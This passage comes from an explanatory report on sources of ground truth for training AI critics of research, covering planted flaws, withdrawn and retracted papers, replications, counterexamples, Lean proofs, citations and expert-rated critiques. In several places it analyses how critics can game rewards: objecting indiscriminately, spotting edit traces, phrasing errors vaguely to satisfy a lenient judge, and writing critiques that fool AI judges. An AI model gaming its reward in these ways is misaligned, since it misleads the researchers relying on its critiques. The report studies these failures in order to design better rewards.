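An edit meant to plant a flaw may not make a design worse. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 pairs of designs, each containing an original and an edited version. The reviewers first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and made the design worse. They accepted 166 pairs. The sample deliberately included many pairs that strong models had failed. After correcting for this, the team estimates that 86% of the benchmark is valid. In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the method but saw it as a reasonable alternative or a trade-off, much like the "contested choices" in the audit of Saez and Zucman.

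Bad labels were more common among the harder pairs. Reviewers accepted 93% of the pairs that at least two of three strong models had solved, but only 66% of those that all three had failed. A trainer who keeps only the hardest planted flaws, to give a strong critic something to learn, will therefore also end up with the highest share of bad labels. In that hardest group, a critic that refused to call the edit a flaw would be right about a third of the time but would still lose its reward.

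### A clinical-trial test, repeated with AI

Planted flaws also allow a direct comparison between people and models. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers read reports of clinical trials into which researchers had inserted methodological errors, such as a faulty method of randomly assigning patients. The reviewers, who didn't know about the errors, found about 27% of them.

In October 2026 a group led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a rerun of that test with 15 language models. The Polish technology site Geekweek reports that the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors and the worst found more than half. The models might have seen the old papers in training, so the group also planted errors in 58 trials published in 2026 and cut off internet access. The best result on the new set was 99%. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки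 в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) reports that this set contained the same 14 types of error as the old one, and that two AI judges, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, marked the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them. Both judges come from the same company as Claude Opus 5.5, though a fixed key leaves less room for favouritism than an open question about quality.

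Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also worked on FLAWS, called the comparison with people somewhat unfair because a language model doesn't stop looking. The 2008 reviewers weren't told to list every error, and someone who finds that the randomisation was faulty has enough to reject the paper and may stop there. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes a test with nine serious errors per trial report in which nearly a quarter of reviewers identified at most one. Those reviewers may have missed the other errors or stopped looking after the first. The models also benefited from reporting guidelines that were less widely used in 2008.

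Shah's objection makes the 27% a poor measure of what people *can* find, but it is still a fair measure of what reviewers find when a journal asks for an ordinary review. The objection doesn't apply to the models' 96%, which is strong evidence that they can recognise these 14 kinds of error.

Models have more trouble with other flaws. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles from 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of them. Clinical trials follow strict conventions, so a departure stands out, whereas Hamroun's flaws were specific to many different fields. The instructions may also matter. Hamroun asked for peer-review reports, and Liu and Shah had found that GPT-4 caught more planted errors when asked to look for errors than when asked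 to review the paper.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

A critic could become very good at finding planted flaws but remain poor at finding the ones researchers make. McAleese and colleagues say that their planted bugs were more severe than natural ones, harder for people to spot and quite different in kind. In research, planted flaws may differ even more from natural ones. An editor who plants a flaw by replacing a lottery with parents' choice leaves the rest of the study unchanged, whereas researchers who never ran a lottery would probably have designed, analysed and described the whole study differently.

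The edit may also leave traces. If the altered sentence fits badly with the next one, a critic can earn its reward by detecting clumsy editing, without understanding control groups. McAleese and colleagues tested for this by training separate models to tell tampered code from untouched code. Small models struggled, but larger ones did steadily better. The larger models may have understood the bugs or recognised the edits, and the second possibility becomes more worrying as critics improve. Ebadian and colleagues give a similar warning about their own benchmark and ask people not to train on it.

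CriticGPT provides the best evidence that the skill carries over from planted flaws to natural ones. It had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. McAleese and colleagues also ran it on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a person who read its critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. A second contractor working without a critique did so for 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is somewhat tilted in CriticGPT's favor, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to and its critique may have swayed the reader. Still, a critic that had only learned to spot edits would have had nothing to find in those answers.

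FLAWS and Tampered ML are tests, and neither has a comparable training result. The main evidence for training research critics on planted flaws therefore comes from an experiment with short pieces of code.

### Flaws that were already there

The method assumes that the paper was sound before anyone planted flaws in it, but few papers are. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to count errors in published AI papers. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that a Stanford-led study of this kind found an average of 5.9 objective errors per NeurIPS paper in 2025, up from 3.8 in 2021. These are mistakes in formulas, calculations and figures, and many may be harmless.

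Suppose a paper has six errors of its own and the trainer plants a seventh. A critic reports the planted error and four of the others. All five are real, so its true precision is 1, but the trainer's record lists only the planted error, so its measured precision is 0.2. Training on that score would teach the critic to leave out real errors, as would penalising a valid point because no human reviewer had raised it.

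Xi and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using only peer-reviewed papers. They also didn't deduct points for wrong excerpts, though each one took up one of the model's ten places. A model that fills those places with the paper's own errors can still miss the planted one and score zero.

If an AI model cleans the papers first, its findings need checking too. In November 2026, an audit with Claude Opus 5.5 reported 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) objects that many of these are the AI's own errors. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist who looked at a few of the claims for Durrett, judged that the first paper on the list was perhaps generous in saying that its simulations matched observations, but had evidence for it. A trainer who changed that paper to fit the audit would have accidentally introduced a flaw.

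Tampered ML handles this problem better because its labels are comparative. Ebadian and colleagues only need the tampered version of a proposal to be worse than the original, which can have flaws of its own. Any weakness that both versions share doesn't affect the comparison.

### Why the critic should also read the clean copy

The same idea helps with the simpler problem of a model objecting to everything, which is the best strategy if the reward is 1 for finding the planted flaw and 0 otherwise. Xi and colleagues capped the number and length of excerpts for this reason.

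Suppose the tutoring paper has 20 passages a critic could object to, and the trainer has altered one. A careful critic makes two objections per paper. It flags the altered passage 60% of the time and flags the same passage in the original 10% of the time. A second critic always objects to all 20 passages. The trainer can reward detection alone, or show each critic both versions and subtract a point when it makes the same objection to the original.

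| Critic | Flags it in the altered copy | Flags it in the clean copy | Average reward for detection alone | Average reward with the clean copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 10% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Objects to everything | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0 |

If the reward counted only detection of the planted flaws, training would push a careful critic towards objecting indiscriminately. Also scoring the critic on a clean copy of the paper removes the reward for indiscriminate objections. Reporting the paper's own errors doesn't affect the score, because they are in both copies.

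Before planting any flaws, Hamroun had the four models review the original articles, all of which had passed journal review. One model recommended major revision or rejection for every article, so a trainer who looked only at its verdicts on the tampered versions would have thought it had a perfect record. In Rust's rerun, the models reported problems in 14% to 29% of cases with unaltered control papers. Some of those reports may be correct, since the most common complaint was that a paper's conclusions went further than its results.

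Subtraction doesn't penalize invented objections that a critic makes to both copies, though. A critic that finds the planted flaw and adds 18 invented objections to other passages will usually make the same 18 objections to the clean copy. They cancel, so the critic gets the same reward as one that reported only the flaw. The trainer could instead penalize every objection to the clean copy, but that would bring back the penalty for reporting the paper's own errors, unless the clean copy had none.

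Experts can confirm that some kinds of material are correct. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, contains five datasets of long written solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked its specific errors, so an objection to a confirmed solution can reasonably count as a false alarm. An expert can check every step of a mathematical solution, but can't verify a year of laboratory work by reading a 12-page paper.

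## Withdrawals, replications, proofs and citations as ground truth

A trainer who can't verify a year of laboratory work can sometimes wait for others to check it. Authors discover their own mistakes after publication, and other teams repeat experiments. Unlike planted flaws, the flaws found this way are ones researchers really made, but this evidence can take years to appear, and for most papers it never does.

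### Papers their authors withdrew

An author who finds a fatal mistake in an arXiv paper can withdraw the paper and explain why in a comment. Such an admission is strong evidence that the mistake is real, because authors would rather not make it. It also shows that the mistake mattered, since the author withdrew the paper because of it.

Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used arXiv withdrawal comments to build a test called WithdrarXiv-Check. They started with 6,018 papers that an earlier dataset listed as withdrawn for critical errors. Many of the comments mention only "some mistakes", so they used a language model to pick out the 2,190 that seemed to specify the error. They then checked those by hand and removed duplicates, papers not in English, and papers with errors that nobody could find by reading them, such as a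 bug in the code. They also removed a group of papers whose comments all gave the same reason, a sign error in equation 1, which was apparently a template that arXiv once offered. That left 1,225 papers.

They tested five models from the first half of 2025 on 245 of these withdrawn papers. A model could report up to five problems per paper, and it scored a hit if two AI judges agreed that one of those problems was exactly the one the author had admitted. OpenAI's o3 did best, with hits on 48.2% of papers when it read the PDF and 50.6% when it read the LaTeX source. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored hits on 11.0% when it read the PDF, mainly because it reported no problems in 64.9% of the papers.

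The obvious reward is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and the other 980 papers are available for training. This reward would depend heavily on the judge. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge, o3 got hits on 80.4% of papers, compared with 50.2% when o3 was the judge. In one case, a model reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, and the author had admitted an error in equation 13. Gemini rated it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation. A critic trained on Gemini's verdicts could learn to describe errors vaguely enough to fit many comments.

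Withdrawals also reveal only a tiny share of all flaws. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used 2.1 million arXiv papers published through 2024, and 6,018 withdrawals would be about three in every thousand of those. Bianchi and colleagues counted an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per published AI paper. The withdrawn papers are also a skewed sample. About half of WithdrarXiv-Check is mathematics and only 4% comes from outside mathematics, physics and computer science, so a critic trained on it would see many broken lemmas and very few bad control groups.

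### Retracted papers, and papers nobody retracted

Journals retract papers in every field, so retractions could fill some of that gap. But the reason for a retraction often isn't visible in the paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, quotes the notice for a well-known *Nature* paper on superconductivity. According to the notice, the paper misdescribed where its materials came from, which measurements the team had made and how the team had processed the data. A critic that reads only the paper can't discover any of this, and rewarding it for objecting anyway would teach it to guess.

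The trainer also needs papers to which the critic should raise no objections. The lack of a retraction doesn't show that a published paper is sound, since its errors may be small or nobody may have checked it. Even retracted papers can be hard to identify. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers used for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that 79% of them carry no flag.

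Thelwall gave three open-weight models the full text of ordinary published articles from eight MDPI journals, up to 5,000 per journal, and asked whether each article contained any "clear errors" in its research methods. He told the models to leave out anything they weren't sure about. GPT-OSS 120B still reported clear errors in over 90% of the articles in five of the journals, and Gemma 3 27B did so in at least 97% of the articles in every journal. The results depended more on the model than on the journal. In *Humanities*, for instance, GPT-OSS reported clear errors in 58% of articles and Gemma in 97%.

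Thelwall checked some of these claims by hand and found that some were wrong and others were correct but minor, such as a missing decimal point. In 30 articles he found two plausible cases, both too complex for him to be sure about. So most of the "clear errors" were probably false alarms or trivia, though 30 articles is a small sample.

Penalising every objection to these articles would stop Gemma's habit, but it would also penalise correct objections. A comparison like the one in Tampered ML is safer. The trainer could have the critic score a retracted article and an unretracted one from the same journal, and reward it for scoring the retracted one lower. The trainer can leave out articles retracted for reasons that don't show in the text.

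### Repeating the study

A replication tests the same question with new data. The largest recent replication effort is SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to The New York Times (2026), a DARPA official wondered whether AI could predict how far to trust a study, but scientists first needed much more data on replication. SCORE started in 2019 and sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018.

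*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. Most of the new studies were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect of the original size. The replications found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% of the papers when each paper counts once. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

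SCORE also rechecked papers without collecting new data, as the Center for Open Science describes in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published studies, did the same for 110 economics and political science articles from leading journals. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*.

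| Project | What the team repeated | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE | The same analysis of the same data | 143 papers | 74% matched approximately, 54% precisely |
| SCORE | Other reasonable analyses of the same data | 100 papers | 74% of analyses reached the original conclusion |
| SCORE | The study, with new data | 164 papers | 49.3% replicated |
| Institute for Replication | The same analysis of the same data | 110 articles | Over 85% of claims matched |
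| Institute for Replication | Altered analyses of the same data | 110 articles | 72% of significant estimates stayed significant, in the same direction |

How many papers fail depends on the definition of failure. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of success to the replications, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A trainer would label most of the papers as failures under the strictest measure, but only a quarter under the most lenient. Results also depend on who does the checking, since more experienced teams at the Institute for Replication found lower robustness.

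These labels are scarce and slow to produce. The newest papers in SCORE were more than seven years old when the results came out, and only 164 of the 3,900 papers had a completed replication. Reanalysing existing data is faster, and AI can help with it. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had language models reanalyse 180 published studies and compared the results with the original findings. They conclude that the models can support large audits but can't replace expert judgement. Reanalysis requires the original data, though, and SCORE could obtain them for only 24% of the 600 papers it tried.

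### Why a failed replication doesn't identify the flaw

The simplest way to use replications as a reward is to ask the critic for the probability $p$ that a study will replicate. Once the outcome $y$ is known, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward could be

$$1 - (p - y)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. If half of all studies replicate, a critic that always answers 0.5 earns 0.75 every time without reading anything. A critic that answers either 0.8 or 0.2, and is on the correct side of 0.5 four times in five, averages 0.84.

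People can do roughly that well. SCORE collected human forecasts through group discussion and through prediction markets, in which people bet on the outcome. Their best success rates were 76% and 78%. None of the programme's three automated methods was consistently effective, but the programme began in 2019, so this is weak evidence about the language models of late 2026.

A forecast of whether a study will replicate can be accurate without identifying any of the study's flaws. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) makes a statistical estimate of each study's chance of replicating. On 70 studies that also had prediction markets, the estimates almost exactly matched the actual replication rates, and the paper recommends them as a cheap alternative to the markets. A critic could learn the same shortcut of marking down barely significant results, and earn a good reward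 without examining the control group.

Suppose another team repeats the tutoring study and finds no gain in mathematics scores. Critics that predicted this for different reasons all get the same reward, even if all those reasons are wrong, as with a reward for matching reviewers' verdicts. Tyner and colleagues point out that a replication can also fail because of chance, an unnoticed difference in the setting, or a mistake by the new team.

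A successful replication can be even more misleading. If the new team again compares tutored pupils with children whose parents declined tutoring, the two groups of families will probably differ as they did before, and so will the children's scores. The study then replicates, and a critic that correctly objected to the control group loses its reward. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication may share a confound, an outside factor that produces the apparent effect.

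Someone has to test each criticism separately to find out which was right. A team could repeat the study with a lottery in place of parents' choice and change nothing else, but nobody will do that for every review point. The objection about the drop-outs is much easier to test if the researchers kept those pupils' scores, because the trainer can put them back into the analysis and see whether the gain remains. This kind of reanalysis lets the trainer reward the critic for one specific remark, which a replication of the whole study can't do.

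### Counterexamples

In mathematics, a critic can sometimes prove that a published claim is false. If a theorem says something about every whole number and the critic finds one for which it fails, the theorem is false, no matter how many experts had accepted it. Bernstein, a cryptographer who keeps a list of errors in published proofs, records that in October 2026 the company Axiom Math gave counterexamples to more than 30 published claims about the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics.

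*Learning to Disprove* (2026) rewards a model for finding counterexamples. The method deletes one condition from a theorem, which often makes the theorem false. The model then has to find a counterexample to the weakened version, and a formal check determines whether the counterexample is valid. A simple example is the theorem that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. Without "greater than 2", the theorem is false because 2 is a counterexample.

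Since the original theorem is true, any counterexample to the weakened one must violate the deleted condition. The model can therefore earn a smaller reward for the easier task of finding anything that violates that condition. In the example, the number 1 would earn the smaller reward because it isn't greater than 2, but it wouldn't earn the main reward because it isn't an even prime. The smaller reward lets the model learn from problems it can't yet solve. The deleted condition is a planted flaw, but here the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of whether the edit did damage.

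The same approach works on published papers. ETH Zurich mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and search for counterexamples. They then had each counterexample verified and graded by severity.

| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
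|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge: the intended meaning is clear, but the wording leaves a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

Only two papers in the later group had major errors. If the earlier rate had still applied, a sample of that size would have had two or fewer about 1% of the time, so the rate has probably fallen. Gehrunger thinks the likely reason is that some authors now run an AI check and fix what it finds before posting. He adds that newer papers are partly AI-generated, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. Either way, this source of ground truth is changing. The errors that current models can find are disappearing from new papers, so a critic trained on older papers will practise on mistakes that authors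 no longer leave in.

The table also shows why a valid counterexample shouldn't automatically earn a full reward. In the earlier group, 64% of papers had a counterexample, but fewer than one in ten of those papers had a major error, and over 40% had only a gap in the wording. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes the same problem in a test on randomly chosen conjectures. Some of the models' counterexamples, such as the trivial group (the group with one element), were so simple that the models had probably misread what the authors meant. The models' explanations sometimes noted that the counterexample refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated", and these often also listed amendments that would rescue it.

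A search for counterexamples will also miss any bad proof of a true theorem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system that checks proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints released by OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision, so no counterexample to them could have existed. The same work describes an AI-assisted manuscript in which OSVerify had found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof and three further AI reviews found no errors, but OSVerify then found another one that invalidated the proof. Using those three reviews as ground truth in training would have penalized OSVerify for a correct criticism.

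### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Most proofs are in ordinary language, and a model that grades them, like the one behind DeepSeekMath-V2, can make mistakes. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, avoids this. The mathematician or AI writes out every step formally, and a small program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 and later withdrew three. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that all three lacked Lean proofs.

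Formal checking can also be fast enough for training. *KAPPA* (2026) presents a system in which AI agents translate proofs from statistics papers into Lean. In one test, the authors corrected a false lemma and the system rechecked the result in 17 minutes for $5.06. If a critic had objected to the original lemma, the trainer could have confirmed the objection the same day.

But Lean checks only the statement it receives. Suppose a paper claims a result for all samples and the formal version covers only samples of more than 30. Lean will accept a correct proof of the narrower statement, and a critic that objected to the paper's claim about small samples would wrongly lose its reward. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, acknowledges this limitation in a set of 68 problems stated in Lean. AI formalized 18 of them, and the group warns that those versions may still contain errors,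 although they have passed an initial review so far.

If the agents fail to produce a Lean proof, that doesn't establish an error either, because the argument may be correct but hard to translate. The explanation that accompanies a formal result needs a separate check. In every KAPPA run, the agent that wrote the final report introduced errors, which a separate fact-checking agent caught. In one draft, the writing agent advised the authors to add an argument that wasn't requested in any review.

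For most research, the bigger limitation is that the disputed claims aren't mathematical. Lean could confirm that the tutoring paper's statistical method works if the places were assigned at random, but it can't establish whether they were.

### Citations and journal rank

Nearly every paper has citation data, which takes almost no effort to collect. Tong and colleagues used citations to train Scientific Judge, a model that takes the titles and abstracts of two papers and predicts which one has more citations. They built 720,341 pairs, matching papers by field and date so that the model couldn't simply pick the older paper or the one on the more popular subject.

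The model trained with GRPO, earning 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. This version of GRPO also divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one has -0.58, so a right answer on a pair the model usually gets wrong gets more weight.

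The best version of the model was right on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4's 81.6%. A prediction counted only if the model chose the same paper when the order of the two was swapped. It did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. When the pairs were ICLR submissions with different review scores, it picked the higher-scored one 88.5% of the time. These results suggest it learned something general about which work researchers value.

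Scientific Judge learned little about flaws. It has to give the same rating to both versions of the tutoring study, the one with a lottery and the one in which parents decided, if their abstracts are the same. Reading the full paper would help little, because citations depend only weakly on correctness. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* found that 53% of a sample of 397 retracted papers still received citations a year or more after retraction. Researchers also cite papers to disagree with them, and a paper with a useful dataset can attract citations for years after someone has refuted its conclusion. Correct work can go uncited because few people care about the question. Tong and colleagues themselves call citations an imperfect signal and mention papers whose influence comes late.

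Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to accumulate and partly reflect the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. They instead used the journal's rank, which is known as soon as a paper appears. They reduced papers from eight social sciences to short pitches containing only the research question and its theoretical framing, and trained models to predict which of four journal tiers had published each paper. In their tests on management research, this supervised learning worked better than reinforcement learning.

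On 120 management pitches, the best trained model predicted the correct journal tier 59.2% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6%, and leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%. The comparison favours the trained model because it was trained on thousands of pitches labelled by journal tier, while the experts relied on experience. Each pitch also had only about three expert ratings, and the experts barely agreed with one another.

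Gong and colleagues describe journal tier as a proxy for how a field judges work, "not as ground-truth quality". They also removed the methods and results from every pitch, which makes sense for deciding which ideas deserve attention but is a drawback for training a critic. A pitch for the tutoring study would leave out both the control group and the pupils who quit.

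## Critiques of arguments and research proposals

A trainer who wants an AI to critique arguments and research proposals has to rely mostly on what experts think of each critique. A plan for a tutoring study has no results for another team to replicate, and an argument that the state owes every child a tutor contains no theorem to translate into Lean. The same problem arises in other fuzzy tasks, such as philosophy, forecasts of what AI will do in ten years, and much of the strategy work in AI safety.

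### Rating the critique instead of the conclusion

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question *conceptual* if nobody has an answer key or an agreed method of finding the answer, but people can make progress by weighing arguments. Philosophers still disagree about utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total effect on well-being, but judging a particular objection to it is much easier. For instance, the objection that the theory struggles with infinite amounts of well-being is hard to dispute, but it barely matters if the person defending the theory has limited it to finite cases.

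The team's dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), relies on this difference. Each entry has a position (a text that argues for something), a critique of that position and at least one expert's ratings of the critique. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics, and both people and language models wrote the critiques. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that the dataset contains 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. Rating a short critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes.

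One position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. In one critique, the objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. The table shows how Cooper and Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated this critique on LMCA's seven scales, which all run from 0 to 1.

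| Scale | What the rater asks | Cooper | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How bad would it be for the position if the claims under attack were false? | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true? | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what it argues? | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing? | 0.0 | 0.0 |
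| Single issue | Does it stick to one objection? | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? | 0.0 | 0.9 |

A better critique attacks the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then her moral beliefs are true too, which makes the premise itself a moral claim. Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0.95, 1 and 1. They agreed almost perfectly about both critiques, although philosophers have argued since David Hume about whether anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is".

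Centrality multiplied by strength estimates how much of a position a critique refutes. Suppose the position is that two methods each have an independent 50% chance of working, so there is a 75% chance that at least one will work. Disproving one method lowers that chance to 50%, a drop of one-third, so a critique of that method alone has a centrality of one-third. If the critique only half succeeds, its strength is 0.5 and the product is about 0.17. Raters often can't tell whether a critique is central but weak or peripheral but strong, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the product.

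### Do the experts agree?

To measure how far apart two raters are, the team takes a weighted average of the differences between their ratings:

$$0.5\,|\Delta \text{overall}| + 0.2\,|\Delta(\text{centrality} \times \text{strength})| + 0.1\,|\Delta \text{clarity}| + 0.1\,|\Delta \text{correctness}| + 0.05\,|\Delta \text{dead weight}| + 0.05\,|\Delta \text{single issue}|$$

If the human rater finds the critique too unclear to follow, only clarity and the overall rating count. On the Aunt Dahlia critique, Opus 4's ratings are 0.73 away from Cooper's. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's ratings were 0.139 away from Cooper's first ratings on average, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5, the best model at the time.

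The team also ran a more careful test with 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them independently, and two others rated some. They then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours, under instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Before the discussion, each rater's ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127 on average. Afterwards the difference was 0.058 to 0.069, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5.

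Only three large disagreements remained. One was about a critique of the position that poverty doesn't make people less free, only less able to use their freedom. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose legs the government removed at birth, and argues that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree. Four raters rated the critique from 0.35 to 0.78 overall, depending on how compelling they found the comparison.

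The raters can mostly agree about critiques. But the premise of LMCA is that people agree more about critiques than about conclusions, and Cooper and colleagues report no matching figure for the same raters' agreement about conclusions. They mention one critique whose strength raters scored about the same even though they disagreed about its conclusion. They also found that disputes over conclusions caused much less trouble than disputes over what a text meant. Both findings fit the premise. However, four of the six raters co-authored the dataset, and the team acknowledges that other raters might have produced different results.

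The evidence that context helps is better, because many disagreements between raters came from a lack of it. In one example, the position is that selecting a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn, and the critique is that the selection harms nobody, since a different child would otherwise have been born. Many people find the critique intuitive, but philosophers have well-known objections to the principle behind it, and the raters had to decide whether those objections should count. They wouldn't have had to guess if the position had included a discussion of the principle.

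Cooper and colleagues also assume that judging arguments well helps people reach the right conclusions. This assumption matters if the aim is to settle philosophical questions, but training a critic doesn't require it, because the critic should be rewarded for the quality of its critiques.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which scores AI models from 0, for random guessing, to 100. Two other tests make up 20% each. ACCoRD checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, if a model gives a forecast a 30% chance of coming true, it shouldn't give a 40% chance to that forecast and another both coming true. The index uses 567 such checks. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents, such as its own copies, will do. Epoch AI notes that these have objectively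 correct answers, and that another 130 questions about a model's attitudes don't count towards the score.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score in August 2026, at 73.6. Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA because the experts' ratings are noisy, so the highest achievable index score is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100). Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the team loosely expected LMCA to start saturating about a year later. DTBench was already nearly saturated, with Claude Fable 5 answering 98% of its questions correctly.

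Of the three tests, only LMCA involves judging critiques. According to Epoch AI, its score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Rating every critique 0.2 too high would not lower a judge's score, and it would do no harm in GRPO either. A more serious problem is that the models' critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, while the team's long critiques are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could score well just by noticing such differences.

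### A judge trained on the ratings

Researchers from the LMCA project tested whether its ratings can improve a judge. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, they trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model. Models that rate LMCA critiques normally reason in writing first, and the team averages several attempts because the results vary. The experts mostly left numerical ratings with few comments, so it would be hard to train a model to imitate good reasoning. The researchers therefore asked Qwen for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning.

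A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so Qwen assigns one to each digit. Its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities. The same critique always gets the same rating, and Qwen produces it in a single step.

The obvious way to train the judge would be to push this average towards the expert's rating. But a judge could then match a rating of 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, which would be a strange opinion to hold. The researchers instead gave it a bell curve around the expert's rating to match:

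$$q(k) \propto e^{-(k-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad L = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q(k)\,\log p(k)$$

Here $\mu$ is the expert's rating on the digit scale, $\sigma$ is the width of the curve, $q(k)$ is the target for digit $k$ and $p(k)$ is the probability that the judge gives it. Training reduces $L$, which is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. If $\mu$ is 7 and $\sigma$ is 1, the target is 40% for 7, 24% each for 6 and 8, and about 5% each for 5 and 9. The loss is much smaller for a judge that leans towards 6 than for one that leans towards 1, which makes sense when the expert could easily have said 6.

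The researchers tested the judge on pairs of critiques it hadn't seen, where both critiques in a pair attack the same position. If the judge ranks a pair in the same order as the expert, the error is zero. If it reverses them, the error is the gap between the expert's ratings, so reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.2 gives an error of 0.7, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02. On the 2025 version of LMCA, random ratings had an average error of 0.173.

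Training reduced the error on all five splits of the data into training and test sets. It closed about half of the gap between the untrained Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that reasoned in writing. On one split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through 343 critiques. A longer run on the same split, with twelve passes through only 262 critiques, reduced the error to 0.053. The main results therefore probably understate what this method can do, although the other four splits had no such run.

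Most of the gain came from weak critiques, most of which were written by models. One test set had 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, 58 written by models and 42 by people. The untrained Qwen rated 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones at least 0.9. After training, it rated none of the 100 that high.

Fluent, confident prose may have fooled the untrained model, but the difference could also come from how the LMCA team collected its data. They had language models write many critiques, had their best AI judges rate them, and kept many that the judges disagreed about or rated highly, sometimes mistakenly. The weak model-written critiques in LMCA were therefore partly selected for fooling AI judges.

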